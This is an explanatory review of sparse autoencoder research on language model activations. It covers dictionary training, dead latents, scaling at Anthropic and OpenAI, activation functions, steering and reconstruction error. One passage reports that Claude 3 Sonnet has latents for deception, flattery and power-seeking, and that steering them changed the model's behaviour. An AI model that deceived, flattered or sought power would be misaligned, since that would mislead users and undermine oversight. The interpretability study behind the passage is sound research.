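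Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately, but their latents were on average no easier to label. Dictionaries with half as many latents as the activations had dimensions got interpretability scores similar to those of dictionaries several times larger.

### The apostrophe latent and the editing test

Cunningham and colleagues also examined a few latents by hand. One responds almost only to apostrophes, and its weaker activity falls mostly on similar punctuation. Removing its contribution from the residual stream mainly made the token "s" less likely to come next, which makes sense for a latent that is active in words like "let's". Two other latents respond to the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". Apostrophes account for many of the highest values of the raw coordinate that best represents them, but very few of the middle and lower values.

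The team found this latent by looking for the one most active on an apostrophe in a test sentence, so the example shows that readable latents exist but not how common they are. Their editing test was more systematic. It used a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should complete text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob".

The aim was to make the model respond as if it had read a different name, such as "Vanessa", in place of "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia-410M on both versions and recorded the latents' strengths at one layer. They then ran the "Bob" sentence again, changing the residual stream at each token to

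x′ = x + Σ (f̄ⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ

where fⱼ is latent j's strength in the "Bob" sentence and f̄ⱼ its strength in the "Vanessa" sentence. The sum covers only the latents they chose to edit. An automatic search ranked the latents by how much each edit helped, and the team added them one at a time. After each addition they measured how far the model's predicted probabilities still were from those for the "Vanessa" sentence.

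At layer 11, editing latents brought the predictions as close to the target as editing PCA directions did, with fewer and smaller changes. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity. Dictionaries trained with a stronger penalty could not get as close to the target however many latents the team edited, because their reconstructions left out more of the activation. The test covers only one task and leaves out ICA, the strongest alternative in the labelling test.

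The missing information also mattered outside this task. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with reconstructions raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 25 corresponds to choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The increase was a large loss for a model that was already weak.

In the experiments, the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error was smooth, with no bend in the curve to suggest a best level of sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

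### A one-layer model at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues had less success with MLP layers, where many latents died. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to label. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of an MLP layer in which they periodically reset dead latents during training and used far more data.

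Bricken and colleagues studied the outputs of neurons, although their results are often cited in discussions of residual streams. Their language model had a single layer, with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its MLP activations. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072, an expansion factor of 256. Most of the analysis used one with 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron.

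A one-layer model takes little compute to train, and effects on its output are easy to calculate because only a rescaling step and a matrix multiplication follow the MLP block. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this nearly linear path to the output also makes the model's features more likely to be linear, so the results might not carry over to deeper models. They cited the Pythia results as reassurance.

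### Testing one latent: Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues studied a few latents in much more detail than a label and a score provide. One appeared to respond to text in Arabic script, which is used for Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, so a simple program could estimate whether a token was in Arabic script.

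The first test was specificity, or how often the text is Arabic when the latent is active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its strength is above 5. Strong activity affects the model's output more, so most of the errors, where the latent is active on other text, have relatively little effect. They could still mean that the decoder direction is slightly off. Bricken and colleagues found that weaker activity fitted the proposed meaning less well across all the latents they rated.

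The latent did less well on sensitivity, which is how often it is active when the text is Arabic. In a sample of texts it missed the prefix "al-" (the Arabic for "the") five times, and each time a different Arabic latent was active instead. When the model's vocabulary splits a character into two tokens, the latent usually responds only to the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between how strongly it was active and the program's estimate was 0.74. The latent misses some Arabic because the dictionary spreads Arabic over several latents, an early example of feature splitting.

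Bricken and colleagues then tested what the latent does, in three ways:

- They multiplied its decoder direction by the weights that lead to the output, which gives the latent's approximate effect on every possible next token. Arabic tokens formed a separate group among those it made more likely.
- They set the latent to zero throughout a text. The model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The only predictions that improved were for punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts.
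- They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and fixed the latent at its highest observed value. The model produced Arabic script instead.

These are the strongest results in the study, because the autoencoder was trained only on MLP activations and nothing in its loss favored latents with sensible effects on the model's output.

The latent also did not correspond to any single neuron. The team looked at the 20 texts that most strongly activated each of the 512 neurons and found only one Arabic example. The neuron whose activity correlated most with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone studying only neurons would probably have missed that the model treats Arabic separately.

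The team chose this latent partly because a program could check it. They used the same kind of check on latents that respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits), and found correlations of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.38. The base64 correlation was low partly because the program also counted other strings of letters and digits, for which the dictionary has a separate latent. For most latents, such as one for text about fantasy games, such a program is hard to write.

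### How readable was the typical latent?

To find out how typical these examples were, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of each unit's activity, because a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic in its strongest examples alone. He scored each unit out of 14, with points for his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the unit's effects on the output.

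The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A zero meant that Jermyn could not guess what a neuron represented, while the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but it comes from one rater, an author of the paper, who scored only 162 latents and neurons. The team had also excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents because they were dead or almost never active. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of latents were interpretable, though more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000.

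Bricken and colleagues also used simulation scoring, with Anthropic's Claude 2 both writing the labels and predicting activity from them. Its predictions were more accurate for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the labels to pick out the tokens that a latent makes more likely, with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

A control experiment showed that the activity scores could mislead. The team shuffled the numbers within each of the language model's weight matrices, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. The latents from this scrambled model had a higher median score than those from the real one. Many of them responded to only one token, which made them easy to label and their activity easy to predict. Among latents that were not tied to a single token, the real model's scored higher. Human ratings were also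 higher for the real model's latents, partly because the ratings took account of effects on the output, which made no sense in the scrambled model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem in residual streams. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, latents from randomised models often scored about as well as latents from trained ones under a newer scoring method. They cite the Anthropic study as a case where automated scores did separate trained from random models, but the Anthropic study's appendix reports the reverse for the median activity score. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. Latents from this partly random autoencoder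 scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one.

The scores also depend on which excerpts go into the test. Bricken and colleagues used more excerpts with weak activity than Bills and colleagues did, and a different measure of correlation, so the scores in the two 2023 studies are not comparable. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the excerpts to match how often each kind occurs in ordinary text, many latents' scores fell almost to zero. A typical latent is active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight went to text where it was inactive, and even a few false positives sharply lowered its score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a 2026 paper that still uses simulation as one of its four metrics, attributes most of the variance in automated scores to such choices.

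### How much of the layer did the dictionary capture?

Readable latents would be of limited use if they covered only a small part of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues measured this by running the language model with its real MLP activations, with the reconstructions, and with zeros in their place. The share recovered is

(loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − loss with real activations)

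For the dictionary with 4,096 latents this was 79%. The dictionary with 131,072 latents, the largest they trained, reached 94.5%.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that almost any rough substitute recovers a large share of the loss. The team reported that a new model with a much smaller MLP block could reach similar percentages. They also expected the remaining loss to depend on a long tail of rare features, each contributing little. The 79% figure doesn't measure how much of the layer is understood, since the reconstruction uses every latent, including those nobody can interpret.

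Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had no satisfactory measure of success and were to some extent "wandering in the dark". Most machine learning methods can be judged by their error on new data, but a dictionary could have low error and still be unreadable. They had hoped to choose the dictionary that described the activations with the least total information, but this did not track how readable the latents seemed. They relied instead on reading the latents themselves, along with the reconstruction error, how often latents were active, and toy models where they knew the answer.

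They proposed a more direct test that would combine readability and coverage in one number. It would replace each latent's strength with the strength that a language model predicts from the latent's label, then measure how well the original model still works. They estimated that running this test on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a dictionary of 100,000 latents.

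## 2024: dead features and dictionaries with millions of entries

A commercial language model presumably represents far more concepts than the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore trained dictionaries with millions of latents on the residual streams of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, about two-thirds of the 34 million latents were dead, meaning they took up memory but never activated in a test on 10 million tokens.

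### How a latent dies

Whether latent i activates depends on its input to the ReLU, which is

zᵢ = eᵢ·(x − c) + bᵢ

where eᵢ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix and bᵢ is its offset. Suppose that zᵢ is positive on only one kind of token, and that λ is 0.2.

1. On that kind of token zᵢ is 0.05, so the latent is weakly active. Other latents already reconstruct the activation well, and the error vector has only 0.05 left along this latent's decoder direction.
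2. The slope of the loss with respect to the latent's strength is λ − 2(0.05) = 0.1. It is positive, so training lowers the strength.
3. A gradient step of size 0.1 subtracts 0.01 from bᵢ and 0.01(x − c) from eᵢ. If x − c has a squared length of 5, these changes lower zᵢ by 0.01 + 0.05, to −0.01.
4. The input is now negative on every token. The ReLU is flat there and fᵢ is zero, so the slopes for eᵢ, bᵢ and the decoder direction are all zero.

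From then on, no token changes the latent's own weights, even if the autoencoder later makes large errors that this latent could have fixed. The latent can revive only if something else changes its input, such as an update to c, which all latents share.

### Why latents die

Some latents are dead before training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model in which one coordinate is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero by about 1. If a latent's random starting weight on that coordinate is 0.01, its input is about +10 on every token and it is always active. If the weight is −0.01, the input is about −10 and the latent never activates.

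They measure the problem with a ratio γ, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the variation follows a bell curve, the share of latents that are inactive on all of 100,000 tokens at the start is

share dead = Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The share is about 0.001% at γ = 1 and 20% at γ = 5. It cannot exceed 50%, because about half of all random directions point towards the average activation.

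This explains why the same settings gave almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. It explains less about dead latents in language models. Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without any on every language model they tested, although their dictionaries were far smaller than Anthropic's.

Other latents die during training. A larger λ makes this more likely, because a latent then has to reduce the reconstruction error by more to stay active. Bricken and colleagues also found that the number of dead latents depended on the learning rate, the batch size, the length of training and how repetitive the data were. More latents died with high learning rates and small batches, presumably because one large step on an unrepresentative batch can push a latent's pre-activation below zero on every input.

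Latents can also die in autoencoders that keep only the k latents with the largest inputs on each token and set the rest to zero. A latent that never ranks among the top k gets no gradient, even if its input is positive. With 8,192 latents, k = 64 and γ = 5, Simon and colleagues' formula for this case implies that 94% of latents are dead at the start. Most of these can recover, because the strengths of the top-ranked latents fall during training and others can then enter the top k. On artificial data with γ = 20, such latents revived within about 200,000 steps. Latents with negative inputs recovered much more slowly, as c approached the average activation, and these latents never recovered when the researchers held c fixed.

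Each latent in a larger dictionary is also effectively trained on less data, because it is active on a smaller share of tokens. Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet all had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The average latent was therefore active on at most about one token in 3,500 in the dictionary with 1 million latents, and one in 112,000 in the dictionary with 34 million.

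### Bringing latents back

Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents at four points early in training, a method they called resampling:

1. They listed the latents that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
2. They computed the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random activations.
3. For each dead latent they drew one of these activations, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An activation with three times the loss was therefore nine times as likely to be chosen.
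4. They rescaled this activation to length 1 and made it the latent's new decoder direction.
5. They pointed the encoder row the same way, at a fifth of the average length for live latents, and set the offset to zero.
6. They cleared the Adam training algorithm's records for the weights they had changed.

A restarted latent thus begins with an activation that the dictionary handles badly. Its short encoder row keeps it weak at first, so it does not disturb the other latents. Resampling worked better than doing nothing or restarting with random weights, but it still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training failed if the researchers resampled too often.

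A simpler remedy is to initialize each encoder row in the direction of its latent's decoder vector, then let the two change separately. This probably helps because each latent is then active mainly when the activation points along its decoder direction, which makes it useful from the first step. If the two directions are instead random and unrelated, an active latent adds a vector unrelated to the activation. This usually increases the error, so training pushes the latent towards zero.

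OpenAI combined this with an auxiliary loss that gives some dead latents a gradient. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, flagged a latent as dead once it had gone about 10 million tokens without activating. On each token, they took the flagged latents with the largest inputs, typically 512 of them, and used these to reconstruct the error that the live latents had left:

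total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖(x − x̂) − ê‖²

Here ê is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error, and α is typically 1/32. A dead latent that points towards something missing from x̂ therefore gets stronger, and can eventually become strong enough to be used in the main reconstruction. The extra term adds about 10% to the compute needed for training.

The auxiliary loss can't revive every latent. Simon and colleagues point out that it also applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so a latent whose input is negative on every token still gets no gradient. On their worst protein and vision models, at least 75% of latents stayed dead even with the auxiliary loss. Setting c to a typical activation before training worked much better, and on AlphaFold3 it cut the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. Bricken and colleagues had already set c this way, as had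 Gao and colleagues.

### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues replaced the ReLU and the L1 penalty with TopK, the competition described above:

f = TopK(E(x − c)), loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

If the inputs are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 and k is 2, the strengths are 3.0, 1.2, 0 and 0. The researcher chooses the number of active latents directly, instead of trying different values of λ until L0 reaches the desired value.

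They trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Only 7% of its 16 million latents were dead when they used both the matched starting directions and the auxiliary loss. Up to 90% of latents were dead in a 2-million-latent dictionary trained on GPT-2 Small with neither remedy. With either remedy, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell.

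A few weeks earlier, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had published Anthropic's figures for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Both teams called a latent dead if it did not activate in 10 million tokens.

| Language model | Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
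| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-2 Small, no remedies | 2 million | up to 90% | at least 0.2 million |
| GPT-4, both remedies | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Anthropic's largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as its middle one but only about four times as many live ones. OpenAI's dictionary had half as many latents as Anthropic's largest, but more of them were live.

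The two labs' setups differ in too many ways for their results to show which remedy mattered most. Anthropic studied a different language model and still used a ReLU and an L1 penalty. It was already using matched starting directions, and it had replaced resampling with a gradual increase in the penalty early in training. OpenAI's low number of dead latents was probably not due to TopK itself, because the ReLU autoencoders it trained for comparison had about as few, or fewer. Gao and colleagues mainly credit the auxiliary loss and the matched starting directions.

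They also tested the 16-million-latent dictionary by putting its reconstructions into GPT-4 in place of the real activations. GPT-4's predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on the share of the loss recovered, a measure from 2023 that makes the reconstructions look better.

On GPT-2 Small, larger dictionaries also generally did better on Gao and colleagues' other tests. In one, they checked whether any single latent could do each of 61 classification tasks, such as recognising a language. In another, they removed latents one at a time and found that the effects on the output were concentrated on 10–14% of possible next tokens, compared with 60% for coordinates of the residual stream. However, they acknowledged that much of the activity of their latents, especially in GPT-4, was "not yet adequately monosemantic".

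### Dead or merely rare

A latent can be inactive for 10 million tokens because it is broken, or because the text never mentioned its concept. Suppose that a concept appears once in 100 million tokens and that a latent detects it perfectly. In a test on 10 million tokens the expected number of appearances is 0.1, and the chance of none at all is

(1 − 1/100,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

The test would therefore classify this perfect latent as dead about 90% of the time. For a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens, the figure is 37%, and for one that appears once in a million, it is about 0.005%. A 95% chance of seeing the rarest of these concepts would require about 300 million tokens. Real text would require more, because mentions of a rare concept tend to cluster in a few documents.

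The 65% figure for Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore an upper limit on the share of latents that could never activate. In OpenAI's method, mistaking rare latents for dead ones can also affect training. A concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would appear about 400 times in 40 billion tokens, which might be enough to learn it. But its latent would be flagged as dead for most of training, and the auxiliary loss would keep training it to reconstruct whatever error was left on other tokens.

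Some latents that are alive are as useless as dead ones. Bricken and colleagues found that latents often fell into two groups by how often they activated. Almost all the latents in the group that activated more often, on around one token in 100,000, were interpretable, but almost none were in the group that activated on around one in 10 million. The team thought the rarer group was a by-product of training, and more of its latents died when training ran longer. In Neel Nanda's replication, the encoder rows of the rare latents nearly all pointed in the same direction, and 95% of these latents activated together on one input. He could not work out what the shared direction meant.

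### What more latents buy

The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training tokens. Templeton and colleagues varied both to find the best balance between them for a given amount of compute. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about the same percentage. As compute increased, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

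Gao and colleagues questioned whether dictionaries should be trained for the lowest error at a given amount of compute. That goal suits a language model, which is used for its predictions, but an autoencoder is trained for its latents, and a larger dictionary can reach a lower error with latents that are less fully trained. They therefore also trained dictionaries until the error stopped falling. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as many tokens, or 45 times the compute. At a fixed k, the average latent in the larger dictionary would be active on fewer than half as many training tokens as before, so the trend can't continue forever.

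For GPT-4 dictionaries with m latents, of which k are active on each token, the error followed

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. With k = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.43 for 100,000 latents, 0.36 for 1 million and 0.31 for 10 million. The second term does not depend on the number of latents. At k = 32 it is 0.20, so according to the formula no dictionary, however large, would have an error below that.

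This floor was surprising because a large enough dictionary could in principle give every activation its own latent, although such a dictionary would explain nothing. The team's best guess was that activations contain some unstructured noise, which extra latents reduce extremely slowly.

### Five ways to choose the active latents

TopK was one of several replacements for the ReLU that researchers proposed in 2024. In the table, zᵢ is the latent's input and fᵢ is the latent's strength.

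| Function | Formula | What controls sparsity | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | L1 penalty on strengths | The original version, which causes shrinkage |
| Gated | fᵢ = max(0, mᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | L1 penalty on the positive part of gᵢ | Shrinkage |
| JumpReLU | fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0 | Penalty on the number of active latents | Shrinkage and weak false activity |
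| TopK | fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the k largest on the token, otherwise 0 | The choice of k | Shrinkage and the need to tune λ |
| BatchTopK | fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the k × B largest in a batch of B tokens, otherwise 0 | The choice of k, as an average | TopK's fixed number of latents per token |

For each latent, the Gated version by Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes gᵢ, which determines whether the latent is active, and mᵢ, which determines how strongly. Both use the same encoder direction but have separate offsets, and mᵢ has its own scale. The penalty applies only to gᵢ, so it does not directly weaken the latents that stay on.

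JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ. Suppose a latent's input is 3.0 on one token and 0.4 on another. To silence the 0.4, a ReLU autoencoder would have to lower the latent's offset by 0.4, which would also cut the 3.0 to 2.6. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.4 and leaves the 3.0 as it is. The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in θᵢ usually doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero. Researchers instead use a slope estimated from inputs very close to the threshold.

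On the same two tokens, TopK with k = 2 keeps 3.0 and 1.2 on the first and 0.9 and 0.3 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the six values, which are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The first token gets three latents and the second gets one, which makes sense if some tokens carry more information than others. Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK in 2024, after Gao and colleagues had identified the fixed number of latents per token as a likely weakness of TopK. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces selection across the batch, so the result for one token does not depend on the others.

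Gao and colleagues compared several of these functions on GPT-2 Small. At the same sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU and about as well as Gated, and its advantage over ReLU grew with the size of the dictionary. To see how much of this advantage came from shrinkage, they kept each autoencoder's active latents and recalculated the best strengths for them. This closed only part of the gap, so TopK seems to improve both which latents are active and how strongly. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) regard JumpReLU as slightly better than the alternatives. Each lab favours the function it championed, and the differences between the newer versions are small.

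None of the five prevents dead latents, because each sets some latents to zero and gives them little or no gradient while they are zero. Researchers still need a separate remedy.

### Dead latents and public dictionaries since 2025

The remedies of 2023 and 2024 are still in use, and on language models they usually work. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used OpenAI's auxiliary loss with the same weight of 1/32 and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all its dictionaries. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested the auxiliary loss on Gemini text embeddings, which are vectors for searching documents. With 9,216 latents and k = 64, the loss cut the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4%. Raising k to 256 without the loss reduced the share to 4%, as expected if latents were dying from competition.

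Dead latents remain a problem in very sparse dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that, on artificial data, BatchTopK autoencoders had more dead latents when they used only 15 latents per input, even with the auxiliary loss. These latents still activated occasionally, which the paper interprets as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

Published shares of dead latents are also hard to compare, because researchers test on very different amounts of text. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, still uses resampling and counts a latent as dead if it never activates on 5,000 test tokens. A healthy latent that activates on one token in 10,000 on average would fail that test about 61% of the time.

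In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, the largest of the recent public collections, for its Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained JumpReLU dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents on every layer, and residual-stream dictionaries of up to 1 million latents at four layers of each model. They initialized each encoder from its decoder and raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 50,000 steps. An added penalty on latents that are active too often eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

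Qwen-Scope followed in 2026 with dictionaries for every layer of seven models. Each dictionary has between about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, with 50 or 100 active on each token. The expansion factor is 16 for most dictionaries and 64 for the widest.

The dictionaries in both collections are far smaller than the 34-million-latent dictionary that Anthropic trained in 2024. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most people use the 262,000-latent version, rather than the largest one, to find latents linked to a particular behaviour.

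## 2024: what a large dictionary covers and what it leaves out

A live latent is useful only if it stands for something, and even a dictionary of useful latents can miss most of what a model represents. Templeton and colleagues studied both problems using their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the model's middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and bugs in code

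One latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge, and its weaker ones include similar bridges and other tourist sights. The latent detects more than the English phrase. When the team gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this latent was the most active on average each time. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the team trained the dictionary only on text.

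To check how specific such latents are, the team had Claude 3 Opus compare about 1,000 examples of each latent's activity with its label. They tested four latents this way, all easy cases picked because they were simple to describe, and strong activity fitted the label very well. Sensitivity was harder to measure, because it is difficult to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept.

The team concluded that one latent in the smallest dictionary represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero, invalid inputs and several other faults that don't involve spelling, so the label "typo detector", which the first example suggested, would have been too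 narrow.

These latents are not simply copies of neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

### Steering: fixing a latent's value

To find out whether a latent affects the model's behaviour as its label implies, researchers can fix its strength and let the model carry on. Templeton and colleagues first split the activation into the reconstruction and the error, x = x̂ + e. They then changed one latent's strength in x̂ from fᵢ to a chosen value v and added the error back. The result is

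x′ = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

so the model receives its original activation plus a multiple of one decoder direction. The team did this at every token. Because the error stays in, steering can work well even with a dictionary that reconstructs activations badly.

With the Golden Gate Bridge latent fixed at 10 times its highest observed strength, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The code-error latent works in both directions:

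- At 3 times its maximum, on a program without mistakes, the model predicted an error message.
- At −5 times its maximum, on the program with the typo, the model predicted the output that the correct program would have given.
- When the prompt also included the start of a new line of code, the same negative value made the model rewrite the function without the typo. This last result depended on details of the prompt.

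Another latent is active on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. Fixing it at 5 times its maximum activation while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2 made the model answer 3.

The steering results are good evidence for the labels, because the team wrote the labels from texts where the latents were active and tested them on texts where the latents were inactive. However, interesting effects usually required setting a latent to values outside its observed range, and at around 100 times the observed maximum the model produced nonsense. The team suspected that large values are necessary because a latent is normally active alongside several related ones, and steering changes only one. The effects of steering a latent may therefore differ from its effects in ordinary text.

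Setting a latent to zero on a text where it is naturally active tests it under conditions closer to ordinary use. In one test the model had to complete "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The two latents that most favoured "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Ranking latents by average activation gave a less helpful list, which included one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be". Over two such examples, the correlation between a latent's activation and its effect on the answer was only 0.12, so the most active latents are a poor guide to which ones affect the answer most.

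Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, flattery, power-seeking and bias, and steering with them changed the model's behaviour. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from the presence of these latents, because a model trained on text about lying will represent the concept whether or not it ever lies.

### Which concepts get a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To see what determines whether a concept has its own latent, they tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

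1. They gave the model a short phrase naming the concept and took the five latents with the highest strength on the last token.
2. Claude wrote a label for each of the five.
3. A person judged whether any of the labels specifically picked out the concept.
4. The team counted how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data.

The dictionaries nearly always had latents for common concepts but usually lacked them for rare ones. In all three, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below one in N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that is a little rarer than one mention in 12 million tokens. Rescaling the frequencies by N made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

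If this pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, and the training data would probably have to grow in proportion. Compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take (1,000/12)² ≈ 7,000 times the compute, assuming the same share of latents stays alive.

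The test covers only concepts with a one-word name, so it reveals little about abstract ones such as sarcasm. The word counts include some false matches, such as the verb "lead" for the metal. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction, because latents can combine. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

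Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in this one layer. With current methods, they expected that finding all of them in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude itself. They also listed problems that more latents would not solve:

- They still had no objective way to tell how interpretable a dictionary was.
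- The model may build up a feature over several layers, in which case the middle layer contains only part of it.
- The L1 penalty still caused shrinkage, which they believed did significant harm.
- The training text included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users.

### Reconstruction error and the damage it does

The coverage test asks about concepts the researchers thought of in advance. The reconstruction error contains everything the dictionary missed, including things nobody thought of. Researchers usually report it as a share of the variance:

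unexplained variance = average ‖x − x̂‖² / average ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Anthropic's three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35%. Because this measure uses squared lengths, the remainder is larger than it sounds. At 35%, the error vector is typically about 0.59 times as long as the activation's distance from the average (the square root of 0.35).

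The importance of what a dictionary leaves out depends on whether the model uses it. GPT-4 evidently uses some of it, since replacing its activations with reconstructions from OpenAI's largest dictionary reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Gao and colleagues found that, for dictionaries of different sizes with the same L0, this loss of performance shrank smoothly as the squared error fell. But at the same squared error, TopK dictionaries reduced performance less than the other kinds did, so the direction of the error matters as well as its length. They also found that, with the same number of active latents, a larger language model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error.

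Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, recount a related dispute. Gurnee found in 2024 that reconstructions harmed a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length did. Other researchers then tested changes along the difference between two real activations, and these did as much harm as the reconstructions. The model seems to tolerate random noise better than realistic changes, including reconstruction errors.

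### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. If the error were noise, a simple formula could not predict it from the activation. They fitted linear regressions to predict the error on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others.

A linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Multiplying the activation by a matrix also predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, depending on the dictionary. Shrinkage would also produce a predictable error, but that error would point along the activation. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so shrinkage is not the main explanation.

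Missing latents are a plausible source of linear error. If a feature has no latent, its whole contribution ends up in the error, and a matrix can roughly recover that contribution from the activation because it lies along a fixed direction. As expected, wider dictionaries have less linear error. But in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the rest of the error, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as L0 stayed the same.

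Suppose a dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, split evenly between linear and nonlinear error, and a much wider one leaves 24%, with 9 points of linear error and the same 15 points of nonlinear error. If the trend continued, no number of extra latents would bring the total below 15%. Such a limit would fit the floor in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, but it is an extrapolation, and in some other layers the nonlinear error did fall somewhat with width.

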